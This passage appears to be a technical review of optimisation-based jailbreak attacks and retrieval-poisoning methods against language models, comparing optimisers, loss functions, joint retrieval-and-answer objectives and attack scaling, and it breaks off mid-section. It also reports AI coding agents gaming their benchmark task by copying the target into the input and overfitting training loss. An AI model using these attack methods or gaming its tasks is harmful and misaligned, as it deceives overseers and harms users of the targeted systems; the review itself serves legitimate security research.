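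The targets were four open models from 2024 to 2026: Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), Qwen3 (8 billion), Gemma 3 (12 billion) and Gemma 4 (26 billion). Each optimiser searched for a 20-token trigger for each of 15 harmful instructions, three times from different random starts. Every run used the same loss function and was capped at 3×10¹⁷ arithmetic operations, about as many as one ordinary GCG run uses. Within each of the 180 tasks (4 × 15 × 3), Ben-Tov and Sharif ranked the optimisers by the lowest loss each reached, then averaged the ranks.

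PAL came first with an average rank of about 3, followed by MAC at 3.5, GCG at 4.5 and RAL at 5. HotFlip came last, significantly behind every other method. PAL and MAC are both variants of GCG. MAC smooths the gradient by averaging it over recent steps. PAL can use gradients from a substitute model when the target's are unavailable, but in this test it used the target's own, so it differed from GCG only in small changes to how it samples candidates, such as testing 128 per step instead of 512. Testing candidates uses most of the compute, so a smaller batch allows more steps for the same total compute.

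RAL is PAL with the gradient replaced by random numbers. It tests 32 randomly chosen candidates per step, yet it roughly matched GCG.

To judge which gaps could be luck, Ben-Tov and Sharif used the Nemenyi test, which gives a critical difference:

critical difference = q × √( K(K + 1) / 6N )

Here K is the number of optimisers, N is the number of tasks, and q is a constant from a statistical table, about 3.35 for 14 methods at the 5% level. With 180 tasks, the critical difference is 1.48. PAL's lead over GCG just exceeds it, but MAC's doesn't, and GCG and RAL are statistically tied. The formula treats the 180 tasks as independent, but they are 60 combinations of model and instruction, each run three times. Counting each combination once would raise the critical difference to 2.56, so PAL's lead over GCG is less certain than the test suggests.

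The ranking uses loss, which is only a stand-in for what an attacker wants. A judge model therefore scored the answers that the triggers produced, and the ranking by success closely matched the ranking by loss, with a Spearman correlation of 0.90 (1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones). A repeat on retrieval poisoning also gave a similar order.

The compute budget affects the ranking more. Both beam-search methods, BEAST and Adversarial Decoding, ranked below most of the others, but they stopped after using less than a tenth of the budget. They did better in comparisons with smaller budgets, because they reach a low loss quickly and then stop improving. At 10¹⁶ operations, a thirtieth of the full budget, the ranking had a correlation of only 0.58 with the ranking at the full budget.

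Counting operations is also a better way to compare attacks than timing them. Ben-Tov and Sharif compared their implementation of GCG with a popular existing one under identical settings. The two reached almost the same average loss (0.60 and 0.63), but one took about 60 minutes and the other 149. The difference came entirely from better engineering, so an attack labeled "fast" in a feature table may be fast because of its code rather than its method.

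### How much of an attack is its optimiser?

In a second experiment, Ben-Tov and Sharif kept the optimiser fixed. They used MAC with the standard loss as a baseline and tested eight published add-ons on Gemma 3, one at a time. They scored each finished trigger's universality by attaching it to 100 new requests and having a judge model score the answers.

Four of the add-ons changed the loss, for example by steering the model's internal activity away from refusal, but none brought a consistent gain. Two others replaced the standard compliant opening with material from a copy of the model with its refusals removed, and both raised the median score by more than half. Starting the search from hand-written text instead of random tokens more than doubled the median score, but the results varied widely from run to run.

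The layout of the input had the largest effect. With a hand-written layout around the request, every trigger scored above 60%. A control that replaced the trigger with a row of exclamation marks scored 72% with the layout and 2% without it. Optimising the trigger added at most about six points to what the layout achieved alone.

This finding about losses holds only for triggers built on one instruction. When Ben-Tov and Sharif built each trigger on ten instructions at once, two of the loss changes that had fallen below the baseline reached about 1.5 times the baseline's median. The gain from changing the loss can therefore depend on how many instructions the loss is summed over.

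A named attack combines all these choices, so its success rate can't be credited to its optimiser alone. For example, Xu and colleagues report 100% success for TAO-Attack on Llama 2, against 54% for GCG, but TAO-Attack uses a new loss as well as the new rule for choosing swaps.

### RAILS: matching GCG without gradients

The jailbreak method RAILS, introduced in January 2026, searches for attack text without gradients. In *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors*, Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard (2026) report a 90.2% success rate on Llama 2 for RAILS, compared with 43.9% for GCG, which uses gradients.

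In each round of the search, the program makes 1,024 randomly altered copies of the current text, scores them using the target model's token probabilities and continues from the best. Nurlanov and colleagues added two refinements. Their loss imposes a heavy fixed penalty on every target token after the first mistake, so the search has to get the opening tokens right in order. The program also saves every text it tries. At the end, it picks 100 of them, half for their low loss and half from random points in the search, and runs them on the model. A judge reads the answers, and the best 20 texts become the final attack.

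The second refinement addresses a real gap between the loss and the goal, because a model can begin with the target opening and then refuse anyway. To see what each part contributed, Nurlanov and colleagues removed the parts in turn, with 250,000 evaluations and 20-token triggers throughout:

| Version | Success on Llama 2 |
|---|---|
| GCG | 45 ± 5% |
| RAILS, search only | 42 ± 4% |
| RAILS without the new loss | 77 ± 1% |
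| RAILS with one final attempt instead of 20 | 78 ± 3% |
| RAILS, complete | 80 ± 2% |

Random search did about as well as GCG, which agrees with the result for RAL. Nearly all of the rise to 80% came from saving old candidates and letting a judge choose among them. GCG also tests thousands of candidates and could save them too, but Nurlanov and colleagues don't report a version of GCG that does. The gap between 90.2% and 43.9% is therefore evidence for the selection step rather than for searching without gradients.

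Searching without gradients makes it easier to attack several models with different tokenisers at once. A gradient over tokens applies to only one vocabulary, but RAILS only needs to score a piece of text, which each model can split in its own way. In tests on older commercial models, triggers built on Llama 2, Vicuna and Qwen together succeeded on 82.9% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, compared with 68.3% for triggers built on Llama 2 alone. On GPT-4 Turbo, the combination succeeded on 12.2% of requests and Llama 2 alone on 14.6%. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 41 requests, so the difference on GPT-4 Turbo would be a single request.

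### Optimisers written by AI agents

In *Claudini* (2026), Panfilov, Romov and colleagues used AI coding agents to invent optimisers. They gave the agents the code and results of 33 published methods, a scoring program and a fixed amount of computation, and told them to write a better method. The agent read earlier results, wrote a new optimiser, tested it and repeated the process. In the main run, Claude Opus 4.6 carried out about 100 experiments.

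To measure only the optimiser, Panfilov and colleagues chose the meaningless task of finding 15 tokens that make a model output ten randomly chosen tokens. They also removed the jailbreak-specific parts of the published methods, such as judges and special losses. The figures below are average losses over five models, on targets that the agent never saw.

| Optimiser | Default settings | After automatic tuning |
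|---|---|---|
| Best agent-written methods | 1.85 | |
| I-GCG | 3.43 | 2.51 |
| TAO | 3.26 | 3.46 |
| MAC | 3.85 | 2.74 |
| GCG | 4.43 | 3.26 |
| ADC | 4.47 | 6.03 |
| GBDA | 11.01 | |
| Random search, without its template | 12.33 | |
| RAILS | 13.01 | |
| BEAST | 13.58 | |

The tuning column is reason enough to be cautious about a claimed improvement over GCG. After an off-the-shelf program adjusted GCG's settings, GCG performed as well as TAO did at its defaults. Tuning made TAO and ADC worse on average, possibly because it was done on only one of the five models. Panfilov and colleagues urge anyone who invents a new attack to compare it with tuned versions of old ones.

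The agent's methods weren't the best on every model. On Llama 2, tuned GCG reached a loss of 3.05, while the two best agent-written methods reached 4.17 and 4.49. This is surprising because the agent had run 44 of its experiments on that model.

Still, the new agent-written optimisers were useful for a task they weren't built for. Panfilov and colleagues used them for prompt injection against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained by its developers to resist it. The injected instruction was to print one harmless word. The best agent-written methods succeeded in all 50 tests, and the best tuned older method in 82% of them. The experiment fed tokens straight into the model, so some of the triggers might fail if an attacker had to submit them as text. Against an open-weight safety filter, the best agent-written method succeeded on 80% of held-out queries and the best published one on 48%.

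The agents mostly combined existing methods. The strongest design joins ADC's blends with a gradient adjustment from a variant of GCG, and Claude and another model, Kimi K2.6, arrived at it in separate runs. The few new ideas were ways to get a search improving again after it had stalled. When Claude started with only GCG and internet access, its best training loss was 2.12, compared with 0.12 when it had the whole library.

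Agents also looked for ways around the task. GPT-5.5 noticed that the ten target tokens fit in the 15-token input, so a search could start with a copy of the target. This gave a test loss of 0.04, lower than any real optimiser achieved, and Panfilov and colleagues excluded it. In another run, Claude began to search for lucky random starts and reuse its earlier solutions, which lowered the training loss but didn't help on new requests.

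### Is "gradient-based" a lasting category?

The two benchmarks seem to conflict on how much gradients help. RAL, which doesn't use gradients, performed about as well as GCG in Ben-Tov and Sharif's comparison, and RAILS, which doesn't use them either, did the same in its own paper. In the *Claudini* comparison, every gradient-free method, including RAILS, performed far worse than GCG.

The tasks probably explain much of this. A compliant opening is ordinary language to which a chat model already gives a fairly high probability, so many different triggers may produce it, and random changes soon find one. Ten random tokens are very improbable in any context, so few inputs produce them and the search needs more guidance. The stripped-down task also cannot use RAILS's best feature, since there is no harmful answer for a judge to recognise. Neither benchmark included both RAL and RAILS, so nobody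 has yet tested this explanation directly.

The label "gradient-based" is a poor predictor of an attack's strength. PAL and HotFlip, the best and worst optimisers in Ben-Tov and Sharif's ranking, both use gradients. Methods that blend tokens also depend on gradients, and among these GBDA did badly in both benchmarks, while ADC became the basis of the best optimisers in *Claudini*. The distinction between blending and swapping tokens is also becoming less clear, because agents now combine parts of both.

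The label "gradient-based" is still informative about access, because computing a model's gradients requires its weights. But PAL can propose candidates using a substitute model's gradients and choose among them using the target's token probabilities, so it doesn't need the target's weights. A feature table would be more useful if it listed what the search needs from the target and left "gradient-based" to the description of the algorithm.

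## What happens when an attack has to meet several objectives at once?

An optimiser improves a single number, but an attacker often wants one text to meet several objectives. Suppose an attacker plants a passage to make a question-answering system give the wrong year for the première of *The Magic Flute*. The retriever has to select the passage from a large collection, and the language model has to base its answer on it rather than on the genuine passages retrieved with it. If someone screens the collection, the passage also has to read like ordinary prose. A change that helps with one of these objectives can make another harder to meet.

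This conflict is between the attacker's own aims. It works against the attacker and can arise even if the target model never refuses anything. Wei and colleagues use the term "competing objectives" for a different conflict, between the model's objectives, which helps a jailbreaker.

### How often do the aims conflict?

Zou and colleagues call the first two aims the retrieval condition and the generation condition. Mu and colleagues likewise require a planted text to meet both at once. The extreme case is a document that merely repeats the question. Nothing resembles the question more closely, but the document gives the language model no reason to change its answer. The 2024 experiments on *PoisonedRAG* included this case and several others, with five planted texts per question and five retrieved passages. These are the results for Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into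 Google:

| Planted text | Share of retrieved passages that were planted | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 100% | 3% |
| A GCG string that targets only the answer | 0% | 2% |
| A false passage alone | 48% | 69% |
| PoisonedRAG (black-box) | 96% | 97% |

On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several articles, the false passage alone made up 99% of the retrieved passages and succeeded on every question. The objectives did not conflict, probably because a passage about a subject tends to resemble questions about it anyway.

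Pushing one aim too far can also hurt another. The white-box version of PoisonedRAG uses the retriever's gradients to make the document more similar to the question. On a set of Bing queries, this raised the planted share from 89% to 94%, but success against one Llama 2 model fell from 91% to 74%. Zou and colleagues suspect that the optimiser sometimes damages the meaning of the text. Success against the other seven models changed by at most four points. *ToxicRAG* (2026) reports a similar mismatch among newer attacks. Its own method has the highest success rate in 11 of 12 comparisons and ties in the other, but two rival methods often do better on retrieval. Each figure comes from a single run, so small gaps may be due to chance.

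Text that an attacker adds to a document to influence the answer can also make the document less likely to be retrieved. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can It Reach the Generator?*, studied sellers who edit a product listing so that a shopping assistant will recommend it. These edits are prompt injections, and earlier tests had put the edited listing straight into the model's input. In this study, the listing had to be selected first. A retriever chose ten listings, a second model called a reranker reordered them, and only the top five reached the model that wrote the recommendation.

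About a fifth of the listings that had ranked tenth before the attack no longer got past the retriever once they were edited. The attack that had looked strongest in the old kind of test adds a fixed instruction to the listing. Only 59% of its listings were retrieved, because the extra text weakened the match with the shopper's query. Gradient-based attacks succeeded less than 2% of the time. Retrieval explains only part of that failure, since about three-quarters of their listings were retrieved. Even with retrieval guaranteed, their listings ranked only seventh or eighth on average after reranking, too low for the final five.

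### Weighted sums and the trade-off curve

The usual way to turn several aims into one number is a weighted sum:

total score = w₁ × retrieval score + w₂ × answer score + w₃ × readability score

The weights determine how much of one aim the search will give up for another. The invented example below scores five drafts of the opera passage from 0 to 10 on each of the first two aims only. The last three columns give the total for different weights, with the retrieval weight first.

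| Draft | Retrieval | Answer | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.2 and 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | **8.2** | 5.5 | 2.8 |
| B | 8 | 5 | 7.4 | **6.5** | 5.6 |
| C | 5 | 6 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 5.8 |
| D | 2 | 9 | 3.4 | 5.5 | **7.6** |
| E | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

Draft C dominates E because it is better on both aims. No draft dominates A, B, C or D. The standard name for such a set is the Pareto frontier. *RAG-Stack* (2026) uses the term in balancing the speed and quality of retrieval systems. Plotted on a graph, the four drafts form a trade-off curve, along which any draft that does better on retrieval does worse on the answer.

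Each set of weights selects one draft, so a single search finds only one point on the curve. To find more, an attacker has to repeat the search with other weights. But no choice of weights selects draft C, because it beats B only when the retrieval weight is below 0.25 and beats D only when that weight is above 0.5. On the graph, C sits in a dent in the curve, below the straight line from B to D, and no weighted sum can select a point there.

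This matters because the real aims are often pass or fail. Suppose the retriever selects any passage with a retrieval score of at least 5, and the language model changes its answer for any passage with an answer score of at least 6. Only draft C then meets both aims. The attacker could find it by setting a minimum for one aim and maximising the other, in this case by choosing the draft with the highest answer score among those with a retrieval score of at least 5.

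The effect of a weight also depends on the scale of its score. Doubling every retrieval score has the same effect as doubling the retrieval weight, so a sum with equal weights may depend most on whichever score has the widest range.

### Separate parts for separate aims

PoisonedRAG largely avoids the trade-off by dividing each document into two parts. A language model writes the first part, a false passage. The attacker checks that a model gives the wrong answer when it sees only that passage, and generates a new passage if it doesn't. This took between one and three attempts on average. The second part only has to resemble the question, and in the black-box version it requires no search.

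*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* keeps this division in its attack, CorruptRAG, but allows only one planted document per question. With that limit, black-box PoisonedRAG succeeded on 52–83% of questions across three datasets and four older GPT models, while CorruptRAG succeeded on 84–98%. The retriever found both attacks' documents nearly every time, so the difference must come from the part aimed at the language model. The paper also tested an attack that optimises only for retrieval. The retriever found its documents at least 99% of the time, but they changed only 1–10% of the answers.

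The two parts still affect each other. Swapping their order in one version of CorruptRAG left retrieval at 98% but reduced success from 97% to 78%. Separating the parts also doesn't help with the third aim, because a document that opens with text written for the retriever may look odd to a person, even if every sentence is grammatical.

### One gradient from two models

If an attacker optimises for both aims together, every token can contribute to both. This is difficult with gradients because the retriever and the language model usually have different tokenisers. GCG's gradient is a table with a row for each position in the text and a column for each token in the vocabulary. The retriever has a different vocabulary, so its table has different columns. It also often splits the text in different places, which can change the number of rows, so the two tables can't be meaningfully added.

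The attacker also cannot pass a gradient from one model to the other through the text, because turning tokens into text and back is a series of discrete steps that cannot be differentiated. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues rule out gradient-based jailbreak methods such as COLD for retrieval poisoning. Methods that take gradients from only one of the models, such as white-box PoisonedRAG, avoid the problem.

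*Joint-GCG* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) converts the retriever's table into the language model's format, starting with the columns. It trains a small neural network on the tokens that appear in both vocabularies to learn how the language model's embeddings correspond to the retriever's. The program can then express every retriever token as a blend of language-model tokens.

The program handles the rows next by spreading each retriever token's gradient over its letters, then averaging the letters' values within each of the language model's tokens. Suppose the retriever splits "sandwich" into "sand", with a gradient of −3, and "wich", with −1, while the language model treats it as one token. If each letter inherits its token's value, the word has four letters at −3 and four at −1, for an average of −2.

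With both tables in the same format, Joint-GCG can add them:

joint gradient = (1 − α) × language-model gradient + α × retriever gradient

The weight α changes during the search. It depends on D, the planted document's lead over the best genuine one, measured in units of the average gap between neighbouring documents in the ranking:

α = 1 / (1 + e^(−D))

As printed, this rule gives retrieval a weight of 0.88 when the planted document is two gaps ahead and 0.12 when it is two gaps behind, so retrieval counts least when the document has fallen behind. The stated purpose is to keep the document from slipping down the ranking, so the sign may be a misprint.

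Joint-GCG planted one document per question and attacked two open models from 2024, Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) and Qwen2 (7 billion). Its success rate was on average 5% higher than that of earlier methods, and at most 25% higher. The largest gain came on Natural Questions with the Contriever retriever. There, when GCG targeted only the language model, its document was retrieved for 72% of the questions and the attack succeeded on 70% with Qwen2. Joint-GCG raised these rates to 99% and 95%. With another retriever, BGE, GCG's documents were already retrieved 99% of the time, and Joint-GCG increased the success rate only from 97.0% to 97.7%.

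The gradient conversion contributes little. Over the six combinations of dataset and model that Wang and colleagues tested with Contriever, the full method averages 95.6% and plain GCG averages 85.0%. A version without the conversion, which proposes candidates using only the language model's gradient but still scores them on both aims, averages 94.6%. The paper reports this drop as 2 points, but its table gives about 1. An attack can therefore get nearly all of the improvement without aligning vocabularies, because each model can tokenize the finished text in its own way, as with RAILS.

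The attacker needs the weights of both models and must be able to see what the retriever returns. When an artificial collection replaced the real search results, the success rate on Bing queries with Contriever and Llama 3 fell from 94% to 62%, not far above the 51% for unoptimised documents.

### One scorer per aim

Adversarial Decoding avoids the vocabulary problem by using beam search instead of gradients. For retrieval poisoning, the beam holds 30 texts, and a language model proposes ten possible next tokens for each, giving 300 candidates per step. Each objective has its own scorer, which takes every candidate as text and returns a score. The program adds the scores, keeps the 30 candidates with the highest totals, and repeats until it has added 30 tokens to each text. A full search therefore scores about 9,000 candidates.

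The retrieval scorer returns the document's average cosine similarity to the target queries. The readability scorer asks a language model whether the text is readable and compares the logits for its two possible answers:

readability score = (logit of "yes" − logit of "no") / (logit of "yes" + logit of "no")

With logits of 21 and 19, for instance, the score is 2/40, or 0.05. Above that level, the search stops rewarding readability, so the scorer works much like a pass mark. The attacker can add an aim by writing another scorer. Zhang and colleagues describe weights that balance the scorers, but their printed algorithm simply adds the scores.

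In the biased-opinion attack, the search had less need to balance objectives than this design suggests, because the fixed sentence steered the answer, much as the false passage does in PoisonedRAG. The document reached the top five results for 46% of queries with Contriever, and for 19.5% and 23.5% with two stronger retrievers. In a second experiment, the attacker added text to an existing piece of misinformation so that the retriever would return it. This raised its top-five rate with Contriever from 4.5% to 33.5%, but Zhang and colleagues didn't report whether it changed any answers.

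One study's clearest evidence that objectives can conflict comes from jailbreaks that also had to get past a safety filter. Attacks optimised for only one of these aims achieved both in 3.5% of cases, compared with 30% for attacks optimised for both.

### Training a generator on a combined reward

Instead of running a search for every document, an attacker can train a language model to write documents that do well on all the aims. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Confundo*, did this with a small model of 0.6 billion parameters and reinforcement learning, in which the model writes texts, receives a reward for each and becomes more likely to write texts like the best ones:

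reward = retrieval + changed answer + robustness to rewording + fluency

The first term of the reward scores retrieval by combining word overlap with similarity according to three embedding models. The second checks whether a stand-in language model gives the attacker's answer. The third repeats both checks for reworded versions of the question, and the fourth favours low perplexity. Since a retrieval system may split a planted text when it divides documents into passages, the training program also cuts each text at a random point and uses the higher of the two pieces' rewards.

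Because the terms have different units, Hu and colleagues rescale each one using the lowest and highest values it took in a trial run. The rescaled terms count equally, but equal weighting is still a choice of weights. Three of the four terms reward retrieval or a changed answer, and only one rewards fluency.

On questions about Harry Potter, Confundo succeeded 88% of the time against Llama 3, compared with 54% for the next best attack. The attacker could neither inspect nor query the target system. Rewording the questions reduced Confundo's success rate by 7% and the other methods' by 40–50%, which suggests that the third term worked as intended. The fluency term is less convincing. The paper's example of a Confundo text makes the same claim three times in three short sentences. Each sentence is easy to predict, which keeps perplexity down, but a human reader would probably find the repetition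 odd.

*RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) includes a generator trained to write texts that keep the meaning of the original false document and resemble the question in the retriever's embedding space. Its reward also penalises texts that share long sequences of words with the question, which discourages the generator from simply copying the question into the document. The attack therefore has a separate objective of avoiding the odd documents that copying produces, which PoisonedRAG and CorruptRAG allow.

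### One image for two models

Some retrieval systems store each page of a document as a picture. Shereen, Ristea and colleagues (2025), in *One Pic is All it Takes*, attacked such systems by planting a single altered image. Pixels have no tokeniser, and both the retriever and the model that writes the answer read the same ones, so the two gradients can go straight into one sum:

loss = 2 × retrieval loss + 1 × generation loss

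To keep the image looking normal, the attack can change each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. This limit is fixed and isn't part of the sum.

Even without the vocabulary problem, the aims still conflicted. In one experiment, the image had to produce a false answer to a single question. It always came first in the search results with CLIP, an older retriever, but in 40–80% of runs with two newer retrievers, ColPali and GME. Shereen and colleagues say the optimisation couldn't balance the two aims. Each combination of models had only five runs, so these percentages are rough.

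In a harder experiment, the researchers tried to make one image that would be retrieved for every question and make the model refuse to answer. When they put the image directly into the input of the models paired with GME, the average similarity between the model's answer and the intended one was 0.99 or 1.00, where 1 means identical. But GME didn't rank the image first for any question, even though the loss gave retrieval twice the weight of generation. If no image within the pixel limit can meet both aims, changing the weights won't help, but this experiment doesn't prove that no such image exists.

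### What should a "yes" require?

A column headed "handles conflicting objectives" would be a useful addition to a feature table, provided that a "yes" requires a joint success rate, the share of attempts in which the same text met every aim. Separate rates can't replace it. If a text meets one aim in a share a of attempts and another in a share b, then

a + b − 1 ≤ joint rate ≤ the smaller of a and b

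with 0 as the lowest possible value. Rates of 80% and 70% are compatible with any joint rate from 50% to 70%, and rates of 60% and 40% with anything from 0% to 40%. The gap widens as aims are added: three rates of 80% guarantee only 40%. And if the separate rates come from different texts, each optimised for its own aim, they give no information about how often one text would meet both.

A success rate measured only on retrieved documents is more useful because multiplying it by the retrieval rate gives the joint rate. Once retrieved, Adversarial Decoding's documents made Llama 3.1 express the intended negative opinion 76% of the time. Contriever retrieved the documents 46% of the time, which suggests a joint rate of about 35% if both figures describe the same queries.

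When researchers test an attack on a whole retrieval system, the success rate they measure is already a joint rate, because a document can't change the answer unless the system retrieves it.

| Method | How it combines the aims | Joint rate for retrieval and answer |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | Separate parts | 97% on Natural Questions, with five documents per question |
| CorruptRAG | Separate parts | 84–98%, with one document |
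| Joint-GCG | Weighted gradients and losses | 87–99%, with one document |
| Adversarial Decoding | Sum of scores in a beam search | Not reported |
| Confundo | Reward for a trained generator | 88% on Harry Potter questions with Llama 3 |
| Altered image | Weighted losses | Mostly separate scores |

These rates come from different models, datasets and levels of access, so they can't be used to rank the methods. None of them requires the document to pass a readability check. Showing that a method can meet three aims together requires measuring how often it meets all three at once.

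An attack may have to meet further objectives when a system has defences. Some systems compare the retrieved passages with one another, or with information the model learned in training, before they answer. *PURPOSE* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds the objective that a planted document should remain convincing when compared with truthful passages. Its attack had the highest success rate in 35 of 45 tests against such systems. In one of those tests, the rate was 64% if answers that treated the true and false claims as equally plausible counted as successes, and 39% if they didn't.

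How a study defines a changed answer can matter even when the system has no defence. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) scored the same 100 answers from an undefended system in two ways. Sixty contained the attacker's answer somewhere in the text, but a judge model classified only 35 as endorsing it. A study that reports how often an attack meets all its aims at once therefore needs to state its test for each aim, as it would when reporting a separate rate for each.

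A "yes" should also require evidence that the aims conflicted. The simplest evidence is how often texts optimised for only one aim meet all of them. On HotpotQA, a false passage with no retrieval part succeeded every time, so PoisonedRAG's 99% there doesn't show that it can resolve a conflict. On Natural Questions, the false passage alone succeeded 69% of the time and PoisonedRAG succeeded 97% of the time, which does show it. Adversarial Decoding passes this test for jailbreaks that have to get past a filter, but has not yet passed it for retrieval poisoning.

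## What makes an attack scale?

An attack can meet all its objectives and still be impractical if every new question needs another long search. Researchers call an attack scalable when it stays effective or affordable as something grows, but they have at least five different things in mind:

- the length of the attack text, measured by how much more computation a longer text takes to find
- the length of the output, measured by success on short and long answers
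- the number of requests covered, measured by how well one text works on requests that played no part in the search
- the attacker's budget, measured by how fast success rises with more attempts or computation
- the size of the target model, measured by how the cost or success of the attack changes from small models to large ones

### Longer attack texts

The cost of beam search is easy to work out:

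number of scorings = texts in the beam × candidates per text × length in tokens

The settings that Zhang and colleagues use for retrieval poisoning (30, 10 and 30) give the total of about 9,000 mentioned earlier. The exact number is 8,510, because the search starts from a single text and needs two steps to fill the beam. With the other settings unchanged, a text of 300 tokens would need about 90,000. Their jailbreaks use a beam of 10 and need only about 3,000.

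These counts understate how much longer long texts take, because each scoring also takes more time. A scorer that reprocesses the whole text every time would process about 140,000 tokens in the 30-token search and 13.5 million in the 300-token one, nearly 100 times as many for ten times the length. Zhang and colleagues avoid some of this by storing the model's intermediate results for earlier tokens, so the model only has to process the new one. That doesn't work for an encoder that reads in both directions, since a new token changes its results for all the earlier ones. The true increase in time should therefore be between 10 and 100 times. Their 30-token documents took just under two minutes each, so a 300-token document might take from 20 minutes to three hours.

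Methods that swap tokens in a text of fixed length have a different cost:

number of scorings = steps × candidates per step

GCG is usually run for 500 steps with 512 candidates per step and a 20-token suffix, as in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025). That requires 256,000 scorings, the same number as for a 200-token suffix. But GCG changes at most one token per step, so in 500 steps it can change each token 25 times on average in a 20-token suffix and only 2.5 times in a 200-token one. Searching the longer suffix as thoroughly would take ten times as many steps, and the advantage over beam search would disappear. Methods that blend tokens may be less affected because they can adjust every position at once. Most published experiments fix the length at between 20 and 50 tokens, so they don't settle how length affects these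 attacks.

A trained generator spreads one large cost over all the texts it writes:

cost per text = training cost / number of texts + cost of writing one text

Suppose that training a generator takes as much compute as 1,000 separate searches, and that writing a text with it takes a hundredth of a search. Each text then takes the equivalent of about ten searches if the attacker needs 100 texts, and about a ninth of a search if the attacker needs 10,000. Above about 1,010 texts, the generator takes less compute in total than separate searches. Lengthening a text also takes less compute with the generator, since each extra token requires one run of it instead of 300 scorings. But an attacker may have to repeat the training for a new aim.

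An attacker can also plant a long text while searching for only a small part of it. When Zhang and colleagues extended existing misinformation, they searched only for the 30 tokens they added. The length of a planted document is therefore a poor guide to how much work the search takes.

### Longer outputs

The usual jailbreak objective covers only the first few words of the answer. The chance of a harmful answer has two parts:

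P(harmful) = P(opening) × P(harmful, given the opening) + P(other openings) × P(harmful, given those)

The search optimizes only the probability of the compliant opening, not the probability that a harmful answer follows it. Suppose the model produces the opening 60% of the time and gives a harmful answer after 10% of those openings, so it gives a harmful answer by this route 6% of the time. Raising the probability of the opening to 90% would increase that to only 9%, whereas raising the probability that a harmful answer follows to 50% would increase it to 30%.

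Geisler and colleagues found a case like this in Gemma 1.1, a 2024 model. GCG made the target opening more than 60% likely, but the model then completed the answer harmlessly. The objective covers a smaller share of a longer answer. A ten-token opening is 8% of a 128-token answer and 2% of a 512-token one.

The alternative objective is the expected score that a judge model gives to the whole answer. In each step, the program collects up to four answers: the usual fixed opening, a random sample from the model, the model's most likely answer, and the most likely harmful answer found so far. It then changes the attack text to make answers with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely. The name REINFORCE comes from the reinforcement-learning method used for this calculation.

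The researchers tested both objectives with GCG on 200 requests, and gave the judge either the first 128 or the first 512 tokens of each answer. The targets, both from 2024, were Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) and a version of it protected by circuit breakers, a form of training meant to interrupt harmful outputs.

| Target | Objective | Success at 128 tokens | Success at 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
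| Llama 3 | Fixed opening | 29% | 35% |
| Llama 3 | Judge's score | 66% | 73% |
| With circuit breakers | Fixed opening | 1% | 2% |
| With circuit breakers | Judge's score | 21% | 23% |

To save computation, the search used at most 128 tokens of any answer, but the gains carried over to answers four times as long. Just making the fixed target longer didn't help. In a version of the attack that also used a random answer, extending the target to 128 tokens changed the success rate from 22% to 24% on the short answers and from 36% to 34% on the long ones.

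Every attack did better on longer answers, partly because the models sometimes refused in their first sentences and then answered anyway. A longer answer also gives the judge more text in which to find something harmful. The 512-token figures therefore don't show that an attack controls all 512 tokens, because a single harmful passage could make an answer count as a success. Judging the last quarter of each answer separately would better test how far into the answer the effect lasts.

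Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, tracked Llama 3.1's answers during GCG searches. The model refused less and less often, but the answers it did give became no more harmful. They expected this of the fixed-opening objective, which rewards only compliance. However, they saw almost the same pattern with the REINFORCE objective, which does reward harm, and they couldn't explain it. REINFORCE clearly raises the success rate, but it is less clear whether it improves the long answers themselves.

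### More requests per text

An attacker can search for a new text for each request or look for one universal text that works for all of them. Biswas, Nishino and colleagues (2025), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models*, tried both with the same method. The method treats each of 20 positions as a blend of tokens. To update the blend, it multiplies each token's share by exp(−0.1 × gradient), which favors tokens that would lower the loss, and then rescales the shares to add up to 100%.

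The researchers took 50 requests from each of four datasets. For each model, they searched for 200 separate suffixes and then for four universal ones, one per dataset. All five models are from 2023 or 2024.

| Model | One suffix per request | One suffix per dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 20.5% | 12.5% |
| Vicuna | 31.5% | 37.5% |
| Falcon | 50.5% | 25.5% |
| Mistral | 60.0% | 52.0% |
| MPT | 45.5% | 30.0% |

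On average, the universal suffixes had about three-quarters of the success rate of texts found by a separate search for each request, with a fiftieth as many texts. On Falcon, their success rate was half as high. On Vicuna, they did better than the separately found texts, which is surprising because anyone attacking a single request could have used the universal suffix. The separate searches must have missed better texts than the ones they found.

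Biswas and colleagues scored each universal suffix on the same 50 requests they had used to find it, so the suffix may partly have been fitted to those requests. Ben-Tov and Sharif's test on 100 new requests is a better measure of universality.

Biswas and colleagues say that a universal search greatly reduces the computation needed, but each step of it has to calculate the loss for all 50 requests. If it runs for as many steps as a search for a single request, it takes about as much computation as 50 separate searches. The attacker then saves computation by using the suffix on new requests without searching again.

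In retrieval poisoning, an attacker can also cover more questions by planting more documents. Zhang and colleagues sorted the queries containing a chosen word into three groups (five for one retriever) and wrote a document for each group, because a document can resemble a few similar queries more closely than it can the whole set. Ben-Tov and Sharif planted ten passages targeting questions about Harry Potter in a collection of 8 million. At least one passage reached the top ten results for most of the questions they had not used to create the passages, both with an open retriever and with an OpenAI retriever available only through its online service.

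At five passages per question, PoisonedRAG would need 50,000 passages to corrupt 10,000 answers. But its passages can give a specific false answer to each question, which a universal document can't do. A universal text works best when the attacker wants the same thing every time, such as a compliant opening or a bad opinion of one product, and the request can then supply the details.

### Bigger budgets

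The simplest way to spend a larger budget is to keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

chance of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 1%, the chance is 63% after 100 attempts and 95% after 300. It is tempting to measure the average success rate over a set of requests and put that into the formula as p. The result is too high whenever some requests are harder than others. Here are four invented requests, with percentages rounded:

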